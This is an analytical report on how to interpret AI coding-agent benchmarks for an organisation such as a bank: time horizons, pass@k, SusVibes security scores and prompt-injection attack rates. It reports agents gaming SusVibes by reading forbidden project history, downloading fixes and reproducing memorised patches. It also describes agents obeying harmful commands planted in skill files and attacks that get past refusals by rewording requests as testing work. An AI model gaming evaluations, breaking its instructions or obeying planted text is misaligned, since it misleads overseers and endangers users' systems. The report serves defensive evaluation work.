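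Longer tasks should help measure very capable models. They do little to help an organisation that wants to know about 99% reliability, because METR expects that measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks.

Companies' measurements of their own work give lower figures than the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves its models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. He attributes the overestimate to the selection of tasks that a program can grade.

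That criticism is reasonable, but the two sets of hours may not be comparable. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who already know the code, METR's contractors might need several times as long for the same work, which could explain part of the gap.

Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messier work. The researchers checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or actions that are hard to undo. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. A ticket to change a live payment system could easily have more of these features than most of METR's tasks.

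### At least one success, or all of them

Another common figure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It can make an unreliable agent look almost perfect. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.1^10, or 99.99999999%, but its chance of completing ten tasks with one attempt at each is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, as Opus 4.5 does at its 27-minute horizon, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%.

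Benchmarks estimate pass@k from n runs with c successes as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 100%, because any five of those runs must include a success. Pass^5, which requires all five runs to succeed, is 50% for the same ten runs.

Pass@k makes sense if someone can reliably pick out the good attempt and discard the others without harm. A bank can discard a bad patch, but that doesn't undo the leak if the attempt has already sent a password to a stranger. The risk of such leaks therefore depends on every attempt, including the ones nobody merges.

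*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes a further error, in which n is the number of unit tests in a single submission instead of the number of separate runs. An agent that passes four tests out of ten then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two out of five gets 1.000, although neither has completed the task. In the paper's main experiment, which used synthetic data, this error raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the simulated agents are called "claude-code" and "codex", but their scores do not measure the performance of the real products. The paper demonstrates the error in its own benchmark's code, so the size of the inflation is not evidence about published leaderboards.

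The experiments with real models are small. In one, three agent profiles each attempted ten problems eight times, and a check for insecure code changed none of their scores. The check would still pass code that contained one dangerous pattern. Two of the profiles used the same Claude model with different names in the system prompt, yet scored 0.988 and 0.793.

In the other, Claude Code made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task, and two of its patches broke tests that had passed before. It had no permission to run commands, so it could not test its own work. Five tasks are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the share of tests passed can be much higher than the share of tasks solved.

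Jiang and colleagues propose a corrected measure called reliability@k, which counts whole runs. Despite its name, it is still the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. An organisation that wants to know the chance that all k runs succeed needs pass^k.

### Choosing how much unattended work to test

A horizon can help the bank decide where to start a trial. If the bank is considering an agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, it could begin with tickets that would take a competent newcomer about half an hour. Based on the ratio from METR's repository, the bank's own developers might finish the same tickets in two to five minutes. The bank could then give the agent longer tickets until reviewers reject too many of the results, and split any job longer than that into parts, with a review after each one.

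METR says that organisations cannot simply hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, and notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. This applies especially to work where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how often an agent fails in a harmful way. Many failed tasks do no damage. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, an older model, they found that the agent had given up too early in 16 of them. If an agent gave up early on a bank's ticket, it might waste some time but leave the bank's systems unchanged. And, as with SWE-bench, an agent can leak a password even when it completes its task.

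Very few of METR's tasks penalise a single mistake. An agent can delete the wrong file, notice, restore it and still pass, whereas a similar mistake in a live database might lose customers' payments. An 80% success rate therefore does not imply a 20% chance of an incident on each ticket. The chance could be much lower, or it could be higher if the agent often does damage before reaching a correct answer.

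## SusVibes: how often working code is also secure

SWE-bench's tests check that a patch does what it should, so a patch can pass them all and still let an attacker in. SusVibes adds tests for security. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it to measure the secure-and-correct rate, the share of tasks in which an agent's code is both working and secure. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting the result with little review.)

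In September 2026, the top rate on the security company Endor Labs' leaderboard was 37.4%, excluding fixes that a model had remembered from its training. SusVibes consists entirely of tasks in which a human programmer's code had a vulnerability, so its rates don't apply to ordinary code. Security companies have nonetheless used figures like these to argue that most AI-written code is vulnerable.

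### From a fixed vulnerability to a feature request

Each task starts from a commit (a saved change to a project's code) in which developers fixed a known vulnerability. The researchers go back to the version just before the fix and have an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent, instructed not to mention security, writes a request for the missing feature. The agent being tested receives the request and the remaining code, and has to write the feature.

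SusVibes grades code mostly with the project's own tests. The functional tests already existed, and the project's developers added the security tests with the fix. An average task has 67 functional tests and three or four security tests. SusVibes includes a task only if the old human-written code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. The old code would therefore score 0% for security on SusVibes.

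The first release of SusVibes had 200 tasks from 108 Python projects and covered 77 classes of weakness, according to LeiLiLab, the researchers' group. The tasks came from about 20,000 records of fixed vulnerabilities. Five engineers later checked whether the security tests would accept a secure solution that differed from the original fix. They rewrote some tests and dropped 14 tasks, so the current version has 186 tasks from 100 projects. Most published scores still use the original 200.

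One task comes from Django, a web framework. The agent has to write `verify_password()`, which compares the password someone types with the scrambled version on file. For accounts with no usable password, the secure code runs a dummy calculation so that a failed login always takes about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the open-source harness SWE-agent, wrote a version that rejects these logins immediately. Rejecting them is correct, so the code passes the functional tests. But an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist, and then target those accounts.

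SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0%) and secure working code for 22 (11.8%). So about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable, even though the agent's prompt included an instruction to follow good security practice. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with secure working code only to 15.1%. The share was 15.4% for tasks where the reference solution changed a single file and 3.0% where it changed more than two.

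### What the leaderboard counts

These models are now old. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, has extended the benchmark to newer models and to commercial products such as Cursor and Codex. It has a commercial interest in the results because its product AURI adds security checks to coding agents.

*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reported Endor Labs' first results in April, for 13 combinations of agent and model. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest functional score, 84.4%, but only 7.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of working and secure solutions, 17.3%.

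These percentages are out of 179 tasks. Compagna excluded 21 of the 200 because their security tests were too strict. In one task, from the template library Jinja, the test required an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent blocked the attack but failed the test because it worded its message differently.

The secure-and-correct rate is a share of all 179 tasks, including those where the code doesn't work. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 17.3%, and when Endor Labs (2026) announced the results, it wrongly said this meant that over 80% of outputs were vulnerable. Codex produced working code for 112 tasks, and 31 of those solutions were secure while 81 were not. The other 67 solutions failed the functional tests, and SusVibes does not assess the security of code that doesn't work. So 72% of the working code was vulnerable, and 45% of all tasks ended in working but vulnerable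 code.

By June, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* had a new leader, Cursor with GPT-5.5, at 24.0%. The newest results are from September. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, gives Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 a rate of 37.4%, and Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, gives OpenAI's newer model 34.1%. (The Astra post lists Fable 5.1 at 36.9%, a difference of one task.)

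| Agent and model | Results from | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

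Agents have become better at writing secure code since April, when Compagna wrote that they were not improving, but part of the apparent gain comes from changes in scoring. Endor Labs rescored its earlier runs in June, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 17.3% to 21.8%.

A score depends on the harness as well as the model. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Chance also affects each score. When Endor Labs ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, its score varied between 25% and 35%. Fable 5.1 and Astra are about three points apart, a difference of six tasks, and a bank shouldn't choose between them on that basis.

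### How agents looked up the answers

Some agents got high scores by finding the original fix. The SusVibes prompt told them not to inspect the project's history, but SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 inspected it in 163 of 200 tasks. In one case, it used three commands to recover four missing functions. Its secure-and-correct rate fell from 64.0% to 1.5% when Compagna counted those 163 tasks as failures.

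The 1.5% is not a fair estimate of what Opus 4.6 could score honestly, because the agent might have solved some of the 163 tasks without looking. In a later run under stricter rules, the same model scored 8.4% in Claude Code.

Endor Labs first hid the history and blocked the commands that read it, but some agents then downloaded the repaired files from GitHub. So the company expanded the prompt to list the forbidden methods and warn that cheating would count as failure. It also added software that searches each run's log for look-ups and compares the agent's patch with the real fix. A language model reviews the suspicious cases. The company now uses the 21 excluded tasks to detect cheating, since an agent that produces the exact wording of an error message has probably seen it somewhere.

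Detected cheating then became negligible, but in June *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) described two methods that the checks had missed. In one task, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the library installed in the test environment and copied from it. More often, in 137 of 182 confirmed cases, models reproduced fixes from their training data, sometimes including long comments word for word. After the new checks and a correction to the scoring, Opus 4.8's rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

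Whether remembered fixes count as successes can change which agent ranks first. Claude Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if they do, but Fable 5.1 leads by 37.4% to 32.4% if they count as failures, as on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard's rule suits a bank with private code, though it may be slightly too harsh, since a model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway.

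The 163 look-ups are also evidence about out-of-scope actions. The agent read the history despite an instruction not to, so a bank shouldn't rely on a sentence in a prompt to keep an agent out of a customer database.

### Other studies and who paid for them

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise SusVibes for starting from the version of a project just before a vulnerability was fixed. A vulnerability may remain in a project for years, so that version can look very different from the one in which the programmer made the mistake. Chen, Huang and colleagues instead look for the commit that introduced the flaw by running a program that triggers it. If the program triggers the flaw after a commit but not before it, that commit introduced the flaw. The agent then gets the code from before that commit and a description of the original job.

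This produced 105 tasks in C and C++ from 41 projects, all involving memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct and secure code for 25 of them (23.8%). The researchers, all at universities, also ran a scanner to look for new flaws and did not count a patch as secure if it raised an alarm. This catches some vulnerabilities that SusVibes would miss, but false alarms may lower the score. The 23.8% can't be compared directly with SusVibes scores because the languages, models and rules all differ.

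In July 2026, a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, found that four recent models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time and working, secure code 24% to 36% of the time. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities in code, initiated and paid for the study. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* states that the researchers kept control of the design and conclusions. The study reran SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets, so its agreement with Endor Labs' results does not independently confirm them on new tasks.

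Sources also differ on the denominator here. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the 24% to 36% as a share of all answers, while Checkmarx's summary describes it as a share of the working code. This could change the figure by up to seven points.

Kabanov's results on possible remedies are more useful to a bank. A general reminder about security added only one to eight points on the SusVibes tasks. Requiring the model to list likely threats before writing the code raised the secure-and-correct rate to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases, the model's notes included the right defence, but its code left it out.

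Two other security companies had agents build applications from scratch. DryRun Security scanned 30 pull requests from three agents with the code-review product it sells, and found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them (87%), according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. A single pull request could contain a lot of code; one added both player logins and a system for saving games. DryRun also counted 143 issues over 38 scans, but the scans of the six finished applications found 53, some of which may have been in the starting code.

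@IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026, in Japanese) reports that Tenzai, a cybersecurity company, found 69 vulnerabilities in 15 applications built by five coding agents. All five agents produced vulnerable code. None of the applications had adequate protection against forged requests, which another website makes a user's browser send without the user's knowledge. Four of the agents built a shop that accepted orders for negative quantities. Tenzai sells security services and benefits when such results worry buyers, but a bank can check its own code for these specific faults.

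### Is most AI-written code vulnerable?

When Endor Labs launched its leaderboard, it also claimed that 87% of code generated by AI coding agents contains at least one vulnerability. It did not give a source for this number in the announcement. The scores of the 13 combinations imply that about 83% of their working patches were vulnerable. In September, 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches (57%) were vulnerable.

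SusVibes includes only features that a human had written insecurely, where someone later found and fixed the flaw and added a test for it. Because these features are not a random sample of programming work, even the 57% figure does not show that most of the agent's working code would be vulnerable in general. Many ordinary changes, such as correcting a label on a form, give a programmer little opportunity to make a security mistake. The 13 combinations' failures on SusVibes cannot show how often agents make mistakes in that kind of work.

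Security scores depend very much on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 10.1% on SusVibes in April. On BaxBench, where a model builds the server side of a new application from a description, it scored 56.1% without any reminder about security, according to Compagna. The harnesses differ, which may account for part of the gap. Veracode, another security vendor, reports an average security pass rate of 56% on its own tasks in *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*.

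Injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's input as a command, show the same effect. They are the largest category in SusVibes, and the 13 combinations wrote secure working code for only 5.9% of those tasks on average. But Tenzai found no exploitable case of the two best-known kinds, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in any of its 15 applications. Agents building something new could use standard methods that prevent these flaws, while the SusVibes tasks come from places in code where a programmer had already failed to prevent them.

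SusVibes can also err in the other direction and overstate how often code is secure, because it tests for only one known vulnerability per task and a patch that passes may contain another. Its rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for ordinary code.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) compares merging every patch that passes its tests to flipping a coin. The comparison is about right for features like those in SusVibes, but a bank needs to know how many of its own changes are like them.

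### An example with a thousand changes

Suppose a bank's agent makes 1,000 changes a year, and 5% of them, or 50, resemble SusVibes tasks, meaning the bank's own developers would have introduced a vulnerability. The 5% is an assumption and can't be obtained from any benchmark. At Fable 5.1's published rates, about 19 of the 50 changes would work and be secure, and about 25 would work but be vulnerable. The other six wouldn't work, and the bank's tests should stop them.

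If reviewers and scanners catch 60% of the 25 vulnerable changes, which is another assumption, ten reach the live system. That is 1% of the year's changes. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Changes of this kind | Vulnerable before review | Left if review catches 60% | Left if review catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 changes) | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5% (50 changes) | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
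| 20% (200 changes) | 99 | 40 | 10 |

The same benchmark score is compatible with estimates ranging from one vulnerability every two years to 40 a year. Replacing Fable 5.1 with Astra would change these estimates by only a few per cent, so the bank would learn more by measuring its own work than by waiting for the next leaderboard.

The table also leaves out the other 950 changes. By assumption, the bank's developers would have introduced no vulnerabilities in those and 50 in the changes it covers, where the agent introduces 25. Before review, the agent would therefore introduce fewer vulnerabilities than the developers if it added fewer than 25 in the 950, a rate below about 2.6%. At 1% it would introduce about 35 in total, and at 5% about 72, compared with the developers' 50. SusVibes contains no tasks that humans got right, so it can't be used to estimate the agent's rate on these changes.

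The comparison needs a human baseline because the original programmers' score of 0% results from how the researchers chose the tasks. Different programmers given the same requests would probably avoid some of the flaws. *SecureVibeBench* has the same limitation, since it only puts agents in situations where a human made a mistake. A fair baseline would have developers who haven't seen the code attempt the same requests, and would include features that nobody got wrong.

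Review also costs money, because nobody knows in advance which changes are vulnerable and someone has to read all of them. Haynes assumes that each patch takes half an hour to review at $100 an hour. Reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working patches would therefore cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the agent's whole run. At the same rates, reviewing 1,000 changes would cost $50,000. If the bank cuts review time to save money, it can no longer assume that reviewers will catch 60% of the vulnerable changes.

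### Replaying the organisation's own vulnerabilities

A bank can measure much of this by giving the agent the jobs in which its own developers once introduced vulnerabilities. Suppose the bank chooses 40 flaws it has found and fixed. For each one, it restores the code to the version before the flaw appeared and gives the agent the original ticket. If the bank can't find that version, it can delete the feature from the last vulnerable version, as Zhao and colleagues did. As in the earlier trial on closed tickets, the agent should run with the set-up the bank plans to use, including any security instructions.

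The bank should again remove the later history and have someone read the logs. Endor Labs' experience suggests that the bank should also remove any installed copy of the repaired code and block access to other copies on its network. The bank also needs to check the security tests, because a test written for the original fix may reject a different but equally secure solution.

The patches that work then go through the bank's normal scanners and reviewers, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary changes. Help Net Security notes that many of the flaws DryRun found were logic errors, which scanners that search for known patterns tend to miss. Reviewers who remember the old incident should not take part, since they would know what to look for.

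Suppose that 36 of the 40 patches work, 20 of those contain the old vulnerability, and the reviewers catch 14. Their estimated catch rate is then 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%. The six they miss, 15% of the 40 jobs, would have put the vulnerability back into the live system, with an interval of about 6% to 30%. These intervals are wide, but they give the bank a measured estimate of how well its review catches an agent's mistakes. The bank could run the same 40 jobs again, requiring a list of threats before coding, to find out whether the improvement in Kabanov's study is large enough on its own code to justify the extra cost.

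The 15% would still apply only to jobs that had gone wrong before. To estimate the 5% in the example, the bank could check a random sample of last year's changes and count how many introduced a vulnerability. That count would be too low because it would include only vulnerabilities that someone has found. For the remaining 95%, the bank would need security specialists to examine a random sample of ordinary changes made by the agent and, for comparison, some made by its own developers.

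## Transurban's test of malicious skill files, and developers' published attack rates

The benchmarks covered so far measure what an agent does when nobody is trying to manipulate it. A bank also needs to know how easily an outsider could manipulate its agent, and the published figures vary widely. Yang and colleagues, working with the toll-road operator Transurban, found that malicious skill files exploited Google's Gemini CLI in about 96% of runs. Anthropic has published rates of 2% or less for some of its own models. Both figures can be right, because they come from different attacks on different models and count different things as a success. They can help an organisation decide what to test, but neither can replace an attack success rate measured on its own agent.

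### Why an agent can't reliably tell data from instructions

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command.

Current language models have no equivalent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), traces the weakness to putting trusted instructions and outside text in the same prompt. The model has to judge from wording and context which sentences to obey. Training can improve that judgement but can't guarantee that it will be right.

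The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a file. If a project's manual says to install a library before running the tests, the developer probably wants the agent to install it. An attacker could write the same instruction but name a different library. The problem is harder still with skill files, because developers load them so that the agent will follow them.

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security writer Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing it in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A risk assessment can therefore assume a low attack success rate if the evidence supports one, but it should not assume a rate of zero.

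### A harmful command in a helpful file

Yang and colleagues tested the two agents available across Transurban. The company had adopted Gemini CLI for general engineering. It was evaluating Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, for work with stricter rules on where data may be stored, because a company can host Qwen Code itself. Testing these two agents was sensible because the results bear on a decision Transurban had to make. Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code ran Qwen3-Coder-Plus, so the results may not hold for newer models.

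In the study's scenario, an attacker publishes a malicious skill file, perhaps under a name that resembles a trusted brand's, and a developer downloads it. The attacker has not broken into the company's network and knows nothing about its agents. Transurban's developers get skills from public marketplaces, from open-source repositories and from colleagues who copy files between projects. Unlike the company's own libraries, these files rarely go through code review or a security scan before an agent uses them.

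The researchers built the test files from 471 Linux commands in Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to imitate real intrusions. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, for a total of 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step and also contained some legitimate skills.

In each run, the researchers told the agent to review the available skills and then build a simple web application in a repository that contained one of these files. Neither agent needed a person's approval for any action, and each run had a limit of 120 seconds. The researchers excluded about two dozen runs in which the provider's service failed, leaving 5,629.

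| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Exploited, by majority vote of three automated judges | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Exploited, after a correction to the vote | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Exploited, estimated from human labels (95% interval) | 95.5% (94.2–96.3%) | 70.9% (65.6–75.7%) |
| Agent explicitly recognised a threat | 17 runs (0.6%) | 95 runs (3.4%) |

Descriptions written by Llama-3-8B, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer, worked about as well as those written by OpenAI's models. An attacker would therefore need little money or skill.

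### What counted as "exploited"

A run counted as exploited if the agent's log showed that it had run the harmful command or intended to. Nearly all the evidence was of intention. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their set-up, in which the sandbox restricted the agents and the time limit often cut them off after they had announced the step. The researchers consider the attack successful once the agent announces the step, because by then it has decided to comply.

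That definition is reasonable for comparing two agents, but the 96% figure may overstate the share of attacks that would have done damage. An agent might announce a step and then not take it after reading the script, or the command might fail. On the other hand, the researchers regard their rates as a lower bound, because they used only one simple disguise and real attackers could use better ones. The study can't show which effect is larger.

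The rates also varied by the type of command. For commands that send data to an outside server, as in the leaked password example, Gemini CLI's rate was 95.5% and Qwen Code's was 38.5%. The 38.5% figure comes from only about 65 runs, so it is much less certain than Qwen Code's overall rate.

### Three judges and one human reader

The automated judges were three small language models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each had to quote a line from the log to support a verdict of "exploited". Software then checked that the line was there, because in early runs most of one judge's "exploited" verdicts came with made-up quotes.

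The judges flagged between 88% and 97% of Gemini CLI's runs. Mistral flagged 22% of Qwen Code's runs, Gemma 72% and Llama 95%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.51 for Gemini CLI and −0.06 for Qwen Code. Gemini CLI usually said explicitly that it would run the step. Qwen Code often mentioned the step and then started coding without saying whether it would run it, so strict and lenient judges reached different verdicts.

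When judges disagree this much, the majority vote mostly matches the middle judge's verdicts. Here the vote gave a rate of 71.6%, and Gemma alone gave 72.3%. A study that used only Mistral or only Llama would have reported a very different rate for the same logs. The higher figures in the table (96.1% and 74.0%) add 83 runs that the judges had voted against counting, but in which a text search found a clear statement that the agent would run the step.

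One of the researchers also labelled 240 logs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges had split on 220 of these, and the researcher agreed with the majority on 93.6% of those 220. The estimates based on these labels are close to those from the majority vote, but they assume that the judges' unanimous verdicts are correct. The researcher disagreed with one of the ten unanimous Qwen Code verdicts in the sample, which is too small to tell whether the error rate for such verdicts is 1% or 30%.

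The gap of more than 20 points between the agents is probably real, since it appears in both the vote and the human labels. The difference between 71% and 74% for Qwen Code is too small to matter.

### Why the other attacks failed

The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 112 runs, 1.99% of the total. Qwen Code avoided exploitation in 732 runs, but it called the harmful step unsafe in only 95 of them. It never mentioned the step in 377, mentioned it and moved on in 186, and called it irrelevant to the task in 74.

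Much of Qwen Code's lower rate may therefore come from overlooking the harmful step. A later version that read its instructions more carefully might run it. The 74 runs are more encouraging, because an agent that sticks to its task can turn down a harmful step without recognising it as an attack.

Yang and colleagues recommend that companies treat outside skill files as unverified programs and review them before an agent can load them. They also suggest a scanner that compares a skill's description with what its scripts do, but they have not measured how many malicious files it would catch.

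### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's system cards report attack success rates for different settings and numbers of attempts, with and without the safeguards the company adds to the model in its products. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the browser figures for Opus 4.8. The results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier.

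| Model (date of card) | Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
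| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not given | 20.0% |

The 0% for Opus 4.6 is the most relevant figure for a bank that wants a coding agent, but it applies only to a restricted coding environment. If the bank also lets the agent operate programs through a graphical interface, the 78.6% figure may be more relevant. The bank should also check whether the product it is buying includes Anthropic's extra safeguards, because they made a large difference in the browser test.

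The news digest The Alert Desk reports an attack success rate of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in coding environments, but not the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on. The rise from 0% to 7.03% isn't evidence that the newer model is easier to attack, because Anthropic may have used stronger attacks or counted differently.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, has no comparable rate for coding. According to VentureBeat, it covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score, where higher is better. A buyer can't use that score to estimate the chance that a new attack on a coding agent would succeed.

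The results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, allow a fairer comparison because models from different companies faced the same test. Sol's rate was ten times Opus 5's, and a single attempt on Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5 (2.0%). Anthropic published these results and benefits from them, though an outside company designed the test. The test isn't specific to coding.

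Anthropic made less specific claims about its later releases. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model did similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. A model can therefore resist planted text and still do harmful things when a user asks, so a bank should test for the two separately.

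Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November, suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same concern applies to attack tests, because a model might be more careful when it suspects that a strange instruction is part of a test.

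### How 96% and 2% can both be right

The researchers told the agents to review the available skills, so the harmful command was in a document that the agents were supposed to follow. In a typical prompt-injection test, the command is in material that the agent is only supposed to read, such as a web page or an email. The same agent might obey 96% of harmful steps in skill files and 2% of those in web pages.

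The tests also differ in almost every other respect. Yang and colleagues used one disguise, tried each file once and counted the model's stated intentions, while Gray Swan allowed repeated attempts. The models were different too. No published result shows how Opus 5 would have done on Transurban's files or how Gemini 3 Flash would have done in Anthropic's coding test, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the attack.

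The bank's risk also depends on how often each kind of attack reaches its agent. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries, which confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. If the bank's developers installed 50 of these skills at random, the repeated-exposure formula would give about an 8% chance that at least one was malicious. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because developers don't choose at random and attackers imitate trusted brands to attract downloads. Reviewing every skill before installation would reduce this risk whichever agent the bank used.

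### New attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI's January 2025 study was an early demonstration that an attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attackers try. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent comes across planted instructions while doing an ordinary task, such as handling email. The agent ran on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The most successful known attack worked against it 11% of the time.

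Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that particular model. They designed the attacks on one group of tasks and tested them on another, so that the result wouldn't depend on details of the first group. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for.

In a further test, CAISI used five malicious aims, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI also reported the success rate for each aim separately, because averaging gives the email and the ransom equal weight. Running a malicious program was easy and very harmful, so it matters more to a risk assessment than the average indicates.

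Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but repeated attempts still raise the attack success rate for newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares the published results with the repeated-exposure formula's predictions, which assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

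| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentDojo | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

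The rate rose each time, but always by less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that attacks succeed easily in some situations and almost never in others, where extra attempts add little. A bank therefore can't calculate the effect of a persistent attacker from a single-attempt rate and has to measure it.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a later paper from CAISI, describes a public contest with many more attackers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, in settings that included coding agents. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. More capable models were not consistently safer.

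Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A bank with a small testing budget could therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against robust models, although an agent that resists those could still be vulnerable to new ones.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out unsafe operations, such as deleting files, in 25 scenarios. The researchers supplied each operation either as code or as a written description. They ran the agents in a sandbox and checked the commands and file changes for evidence that the operation had taken place.

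They first asked the agent directly for each operation. Then another language model reworded the request as routine testing or debugging work, and revised it if the agent refused or failed. The table gives averages for 12 combinations of model and open-source agent.

| | Operation supplied as code | Operation supplied as text |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when asked directly | 34% | 52% |
| Carried out when asked directly | 44% | 28% |
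| Carried out after rewording and revision | 74% | 54% |

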